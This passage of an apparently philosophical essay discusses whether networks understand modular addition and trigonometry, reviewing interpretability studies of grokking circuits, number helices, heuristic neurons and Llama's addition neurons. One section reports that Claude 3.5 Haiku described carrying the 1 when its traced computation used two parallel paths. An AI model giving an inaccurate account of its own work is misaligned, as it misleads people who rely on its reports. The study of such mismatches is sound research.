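The claim also conflicts with Beckmann and Queloz's conclusion, later in the same paper, that large language models "do not strive for parsimony as humans do", because they accumulate many overlapping mechanisms. But developers routinely use weight decay to train these models too. If weight decay amounts to a pursuit of simplicity in the small network, it should amount to one in the large models. Beckmann and Queloz could say that large models have so much room for memorising that weight decay has less effect. That would explain why the large models' solutions are less simple, but not why only the small network counts as pursuing simplicity.

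Gromov set a network's weights by formula, without weight decay, but its circuit is as simple as a trained one. If understanding requires the "pursuit" of simplicity, the trained network might understand modular addition while Gromov's doesn't. If the circuit just has to be simple, both networks meet the condition, and weight decay only explains how the trained one came to meet it.

A better justification condition would ask whether the network has the right rule by luck, without requiring it to have sought the rule. It doesn't have the rule by luck, because training favoured the circuit for answering correctly with small weights. This is a good kind of reliability, though it falls short of having reasons.

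### Functional and crystallized understanding

Beckmann and Queloz can reply to much of this that their claim is modest. They say that the circuit "functionally satisfies" the conditions, which is a claim about its role in the network's performance. They don't say that the network has beliefs or feels satisfaction at seeing how things fit together.

This reply avoids a difficulty that Chen and colleagues raise for many theories of understanding. Those theories treat understanding as a kind of knowledge, philosophers usually take knowledge to involve belief, and it's controversial whether any current AI system has beliefs. But if the network can understand without believing anything, its understanding isn't a kind of knowledge in the usual sense. We could then accept everything Beckmann and Queloz say and still deny that the network knows trigonometry.

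They can also say that there are different kinds of understanding, and that we shouldn't expect a network's kind to have every feature of ours. This is reasonable as long as distinguishing the kinds helps us predict what a network will do. Otherwise we could excuse any failure by inventing a kind of understanding that permits it. Here the distinction does help, because we expect a network with principled understanding of the sums to get new ones right, and a network that has only memorised examples to get them wrong.

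How far this stretches the ordinary concept is unclear. Queloz's web page *Understanding 3* announces another paper with Beckmann, which argues that the concept of understanding "needs to be re-engineered for artificial cognition". If the concept has to change before it applies to machines, the circuit may not fit the existing concept as well as their list of conditions suggests. Beckmann and Queloz may only mean that the concept needs finer distinctions. But we need different reasons to start calling something understanding than to claim that it already counts as understanding.

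Beckmann and Queloz's most specific reply is that the circuit has "crystallized" but not "fluid" understanding. They borrow these terms from psychology, where "crystallized" refers to applying what one has already learned and "fluid" to solving unfamiliar problems. The network learned its principle during training, and its weights have been fixed since. A system with fluid understanding could find a new principle while answering. Their example of a test for fluid understanding is ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

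This distinction explains why we shouldn't expect the network to work out addition with a different modulus on the spot, but not why it can do so little with the principle it already has. A retired surveyor who hasn't learned any new mathematics in forty years has crystallized understanding of the angle-addition identities, yet she can still use them to find the height of a church tower and to spot an apprentice's sign error. Whether understanding is crystallized depends on when someone acquired it, while the builder's ladder tests how widely they can apply it.

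### Understanding addition and understanding trigonometry

The examples Beckmann and Queloz give of what the principle unifies, such as 55 + 71 = 13, are facts about addition. They never claim that the network understands trigonometry, and most of their conditions are much harder to meet for trigonometry than for addition.

The evidence may not even show that the network understands addition. A network trained on sums modulo 112 could not distinguish them from products modulo 113, so if it understands anything, it understands the pattern the two operations share.

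Understanding trigonometry requires connecting different facts, including the cosine identity. Someone who understands this identity can explain why it is true. On a circle of radius 1, we can get from the centre to the point at angle y by walking a distance cos y in the direction of angle zero, then making a quarter turn anticlockwise and walking sin y. If we rotate this route by an angle x, it ends at the point at angle x + y. The first part now ends at (cos x cos y, sin x cos y). The second part points in the direction (−sin x, cos x), so it adds (−sin x sin y, cos x sin y). Adding the coordinates gives cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y.

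The network has nothing like this explanation. It uses the identities, or an approximation to them, but no part of it derives them from simpler facts about rotation.

We also need to connect the sines and cosines of particular angles, and the identities let us do this. One step round the circle of 113 is about 3.19 degrees, with cosine 0.998 and sine 0.056. Putting this angle in for both x and y gives 0.994 and 0.111, the cosine and sine of two steps. Adding one more step each time gives all the others. Someone who understands the identities therefore needs to remember only one pair of values and can work out the rest.

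The network stores each sine and cosine of its inputs separately in its embedding table. Beckmann and Queloz distinguish memorising facts from finding what connects them. By that distinction, the network has a principle for its sums but only a lookup table for these values.

The neurons do connect these values, since they take the coordinates for 55 and 71 and produce the coordinates for 13. That is a good reason to credit the network with some grasp of how turns combine, but the network can't apply this to its own table. If we erased the row for 55, the network would still answer 55 when given 54 and 1, because its neurons would compute where 55 belongs on each circle. Yet if we then gave it 55 and 71, it couldn't use that result to fill in the missing row.

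## Do language models use the trigonometry they can state?

The one-layer network can't state anything about cosines. A language model, a network trained to predict the next word of a text, can write out both angle-addition identities on request, and it can also add. If it adds in roughly the way the one-layer network does, a single system contains both a statement of the identities and a circuit that conforms to them, and we can ask whether the two are related.

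### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for circles in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, three language models with six to eight billion weights each. They gave each model all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99, using ordinary addition without wrapping round. GPT-J got 80.5 per cent right, Pythia 77.2 per cent and Llama 98 per cent.

Inside the models, numbers are arranged along a line in order of size and also around four circles, on which they repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this whole arrangement a helix, because a point that goes round a circle while moving along a line traces one. The small network's frequencies differed from one training run to the next, but the language models' periods seem to reflect how people write numbers in base ten. A number's position on the circle with period 10 shows its last digit, and its position on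 the circle with period 2 shows whether it is even.

They propose that the models then add by the Clock procedure, which rotates one number's position on a circle by the other number's angle. For 36 + 59, on the circle with period 10, 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324 degrees. These add up to 540 degrees, which is the same as 180 degrees, the position of every number ending in 5. On the circle with period 100, 36 is at 129.6 degrees and 59 is at 212.4 degrees, which add up to 342 degrees, the position of 95. Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on that circle, so the circles with shorter periods help to tell 95 from 94 and 96.

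To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers ran it on sums with the wrong first number, such as 12 + 59 instead of 36 + 59. Partway through, they replaced the model's internal record of the wrong number with a record of the right one and measured how much the score of the right answer rose.

| Record of the right number | Rise in the right answer's score |
|---|---|
| The model's own activity for that number | 8.34 |
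| One line and four circles | 7.21 |
| Four circles without the line | 6.83 |
| The nine directions in which the activity varies most | 6.13 |
| A polynomial with nine powers of the number | 3.09 |

A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result. The result also bears on whether a network that learns ordinary sums would add sizes along a line instead of using waves. GPT-J has the line, but it relies almost entirely on the circles to add, and Kantamneni and Tegmark's preliminary results suggest that the line is too noisy for accurate addition.

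Researchers could trace most of the procedure in GPT-J. Attention copies the positions of both numbers to the end of the sum, the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the answer, and later layers turn it into a word. About 1 per cent of the neurons were enough for GPT-J to complete 80 per cent of the sums. When waves fitted to those neurons' inputs replaced the real inputs, the model did roughly three quarters as well.

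Kantamneni and Tegmark did not find the step that would use the trigonometric identities. They suppose that the middle layers perform it, but admit that they are "unable to isolate this computation in the model". Something like the Pizza algorithm could also turn the positions of two numbers into the position of their sum. The paper's title, *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, therefore goes further than its experiments. Kantamneni and Tegmark allow that the Clock may be one of several methods, especially in Llama, where the helix for the answer had less influence.

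### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues also studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with two versions of Llama 3, in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024). They concluded that these models don't add by an algorithm. Each important neuron seemed to apply a rule of thumb. For example, one neuron in Llama responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, such as 226 − 68, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond when the first number is even. Many of these rules together favour the answer, 158, though none gives it alone.

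The researchers sorted the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation by the patterns they responded to, and 91 per cent fitted at least one rule of this kind. They then switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. On problems where the rule applied, accuracy fell by an average of 29 points from 95 per cent, and it usually fell less on other problems. When Llama got a problem wrong, it still had enough applicable rules, but they gave the right answer less support.

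Pythia acquired the same rules gradually over training, with nothing like grokking, and they accounted for most of its arithmetic from the earliest stage examined.

The two accounts overlap more than one would expect from their titles. A neuron that responds to even numbers tracks position on the circle with period 2, and one that responds to results from 150 to 180 tracks position on the number line. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use waves, but call this "only a partial view". One could also describe each neuron in the small modular network as a rule of thumb that favours answers on one side of a circle, although the neurons together carry out a single procedure. So finding rules of thumb in individual neurons doesn't show that the model lacks an algorithm. That depends on whether neurons with the same period combine into a rotation that works for every pair of numbers, or whether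 some pairs just happen to be covered better than others.

### An addition module

The best evidence that they do combine comes from Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, a study led by the interpretability company Goodfire. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. It does not go six steps round a circle from August, even though earlier work had shown that Llama arranges the months in one.

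The researchers showed this by copying activity from one question into another. When they inserted the activity from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, Llama tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. Across all the month questions, it gave the expected sum (or that sum plus 100) more than 60 per cent of the time, and never a month. Even when Llama had named the wrong month, as it did for "twenty months after October", it had often computed the right sum.

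Just 28 neurons in one layer of Llama do most of the adding. Switching them off cut accuracy on plain sums from 95 to 24 per cent, while switching off all the other MLP neurons in that layer only cut it to 86. The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. When Llama works out four hours after 18:00, the outputs of each group add up to an arrow pointing at the position of 22 on that group's circle. We would expect this if each group carries out a rotation, and it's hard to explain if the neurons follow an unordered set of rules.

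Llama's neurons can also multiply more directly than the small network's, because each one computes two quantities from its input and multiplies them. In calendar questions, about 17 of the 28 neurons compute one quantity from each number. For example, one neuron's first quantity responds when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and its second responds when the number of hours to add is one more than a multiple of five. The angle-addition identities need products like these. But in plain sums, both of every neuron's quantities depend on both numbers, and an arrow that points at the right sum is compatible with several formulas. Nobody seems to have shown for Llama, as Nanda and colleagues did for the small network, that the products occur in the proportions the identities require.

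Unlike the small network, Llama uses its circles for several tasks without retraining. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) calls this circuit general and reliable, and says we can expect Llama to handle new kinds of addition as long as it keeps using the circuit and the circuit controls its answers.

That condition is not always met. Llama got only 82 per cent of month questions right even when the interval was at most a year, and most of its mistakes came when it had to go past December. The researchers could change its answers by altering the circles, but only by making the signals about ten times their normal strength, and Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* calls the story "compelling, but incomplete". Llama also did badly when asked explicitly to do modular arithmetic, with moduli 7, 12 and 24. It can usually find the month six months after August,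 but that doesn't mean it can work out 8 + 6 modulo 12 when asked in those words.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. They replaced parts of the model with features that are easier to interpret, traced how these features affected one another, and checked the results by intervening on the original model.

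"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that Claude computes 36 + 59 along two paths at once. One path adds something near 36 to something near 60 and gets something near 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to get an answer ending in 5. Together these give 95.

*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* reports a similar division of labour, in which slow waves estimate the size of the answer and fast waves determine details such as whether it is odd or even. But Lindsey and colleagues describe the last-digit step as looking up 6 + 9 in a memorised table, while Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the corresponding step in their models as a turn round a circle. Claude may do this step differently from those models, or the descriptions may differ because the research methods do. Any lookup table can be written as a sum of waves, and a method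 designed to find features active on only a few inputs might split a rotation into pieces that look like table entries.

The last-digit step isn't used only for questions about sums. The same feature was active when Claude predicted the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the first volume was 1959, and 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers swapped the feature for one that adds 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

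Lindsey and colleagues then asked Claude how it had got 95. Claude answered that it had used the method children learn at school, adding the ones to get 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. But when the researchers traced how Claude had produced 95 in that conversation, they found the same two paths as before. According to them, the mismatch arose because Claude learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, but learned to do sums through training that strengthened whatever connections gave the right numbers.

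This is one sum in one model, and the researchers say their tracing method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try. Claude's account was also partly right, since one path did combine 6 and 9. Some models may actually carry. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) found information about carries inside a version of Llama 3 as it added longer numbers. *Close enough?* (2026) describes an account in which errors in ten-digit sums tend to be off by one because noise pushes an internal carry signal over the boundary between digits. "I carried the 1" might be closer to the truth for these sums than for 36 + 59.

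### Can a model report how it adds?

A wrong report may still be connected to the calculation. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that when a model explains an answer, it runs a new computation that starts from the answer already given. That computation might make up a plausible story from the answer alone, or it might draw on whatever produced the answer without mentioning it. The explanation would read the same either way, so we have to look inside the model to tell which happened. Researchers could leave 95 in the conversation and block both addition paths while Claude wrote its explanation. If Claude still described carrying the 1, the description wouldn't depend on those paths.

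Some philosophers and researchers make such a connection part of the definition of introspection. According to *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), a model introspects only if the state or process it reports helped to cause the report. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) also requires the report to be accurate, and the model to have registered the fact about itself before or while reporting it. Claude's account of carrying is inaccurate, which is enough to fail this second definition.

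Arithmetic can also be disconnected from a model's other abilities. The models in *The Validation Gap* (2025) could always compute the right result of an equation such as 5 + 8 = 13, but had trouble detecting when the given result was wrong. They checked the equation in their middle layers, before the later layers computed the answer. When the researchers bridged this gap between the layers, the models caught many more of the errors, so in this case we know that one part of the model had information that another part needed.

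*Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) reverses Dennett's phrase. It argues that language models can explain how to multiply and still fail to multiply reliably, because they process requests for explanations and calculations in separate regions of their internal space. But two kinds of request can produce different patterns of activity and still share information. *On Representational Dissociation of Language and Arithmetic in Large Language Models* (2025) found that word problems formed a cluster separate from both language and arithmetic, even though they need both. The explanation also may not show comprehension, since a model could have memorized it.

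Training can improve a model's descriptions of its own internal features. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B to describe what those features respond to. On a scale where the reference descriptions score 100, the trained copy scored 76 and an untrained one scored 40. A different model of the same size, trained to describe Llama's features, scored 70. The researchers take the trained copy's lead over this model as evidence that a model has some privileged access to its own workings.

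They didn't ask about arithmetic, but they used the model with the addition module, so researchers could train it to describe those 28 neurons. If this succeeded, we would know that training can connect a model's words to its circuit, but not that they were connected before. There seems to be no large test yet of whether models can report how they add, so we have to rely on the single example of 36 + 59 more than we should.

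### Stating an identity and conforming to it

Suppose we ask Llama for the sine of 75 degrees and let it write out its working. It might apply the sine identity to 45 and 30 degrees, as the builder did for her ladder. It would then be using the identity as a premise, which is what explicit knowledge requires. (Some philosophers would deny that a language model's sentences express knowledge at all.)

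Llama's answer also relies on the sum 45 + 30 = 75. If Llama adds as these studies describe, it places 45 at 162 degrees and 30 at 108 degrees on a circle with period 100, and these angles add to 270 degrees, the position of 75. The 45-degree angle in the question is therefore represented by an angle of 162 degrees in the circuit, as the number 45 would be if Llama were adding 45 apples to 30 apples. Its answer would depend on trigonometry twice, in the formula it wrote down and in the circuit that added the numbers, and nothing in the calculation would link the two.

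Researchers could test whether the written identities and the addition circuit are linked in some other way by retraining Llama to write both identities with the wrong sign, then checking its sums. A circuit that followed the reversed identities would subtract, so if the written formulas guided the circuit, Llama would start subtracting when asked to add, which would be very surprising. Researchers could also switch off the 28 neurons and ask for the identities. If Llama still wrote them correctly, its ability to state them wouldn't depend on the circuit that adds.

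Both experiments will probably show that neither ability affects the other. The small network learned its circuit without reading any trigonometry, and a language model could learn the identities from textbooks without being able to add. Having both abilities in one model doesn't connect them. A model's correct statement of the identities is therefore not evidence that its addition circuit contains that knowledge, and the circuit doesn't show that the model understands what it has written.

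### People misdescribe how they calculate

One reply is that people are no better at explaining their own thinking. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often have no access to the processes behind their own judgements, and explain them with whatever seems plausible. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) adds that when we ask a person why she said something, we expect reasons rather than a list of which neurons fired, and a language model can give reasons too.

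When the researchers asked Claude how it got 36 + 59 = 95, it wrongly said that it had carried the 1. Carrying the 1 is an excellent reason to believe the answer, but it isn't how Claude got it. Claude could have given a better account without mentioning neurons, by saying that it estimated the total and worked out the last digit separately. A person might describe a method in the same way.

Some of people's reports about their own thinking are more reliable than others. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) suggests that people may be able to report information they used in thinking even when they have no access to the process that used it. Someone who adds 36 and 60 and then subtracts 1 can usually tell us so, because she had 96 in mind before she subtracted, but she can't tell us how she knew that 36 and 60 make 96. Claude answered in one word, so it had no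 written steps to look back on. If it had first written out the carrying, it could have read those steps, and its account would have been more likely to be true.

The reply does show that someone can be wrong about their own method and still know the subject. Imagine a trigonometry teacher whose brain, like a fruit fly's, tracks which way she is facing by adding waves. She doesn't know this, and if we asked how she keeps her bearings, she might talk about landmarks. We would still say she knows the angle-addition identities, because she can prove and use them. But we wouldn't say she had known them since before she could talk just because the circuit was already there.
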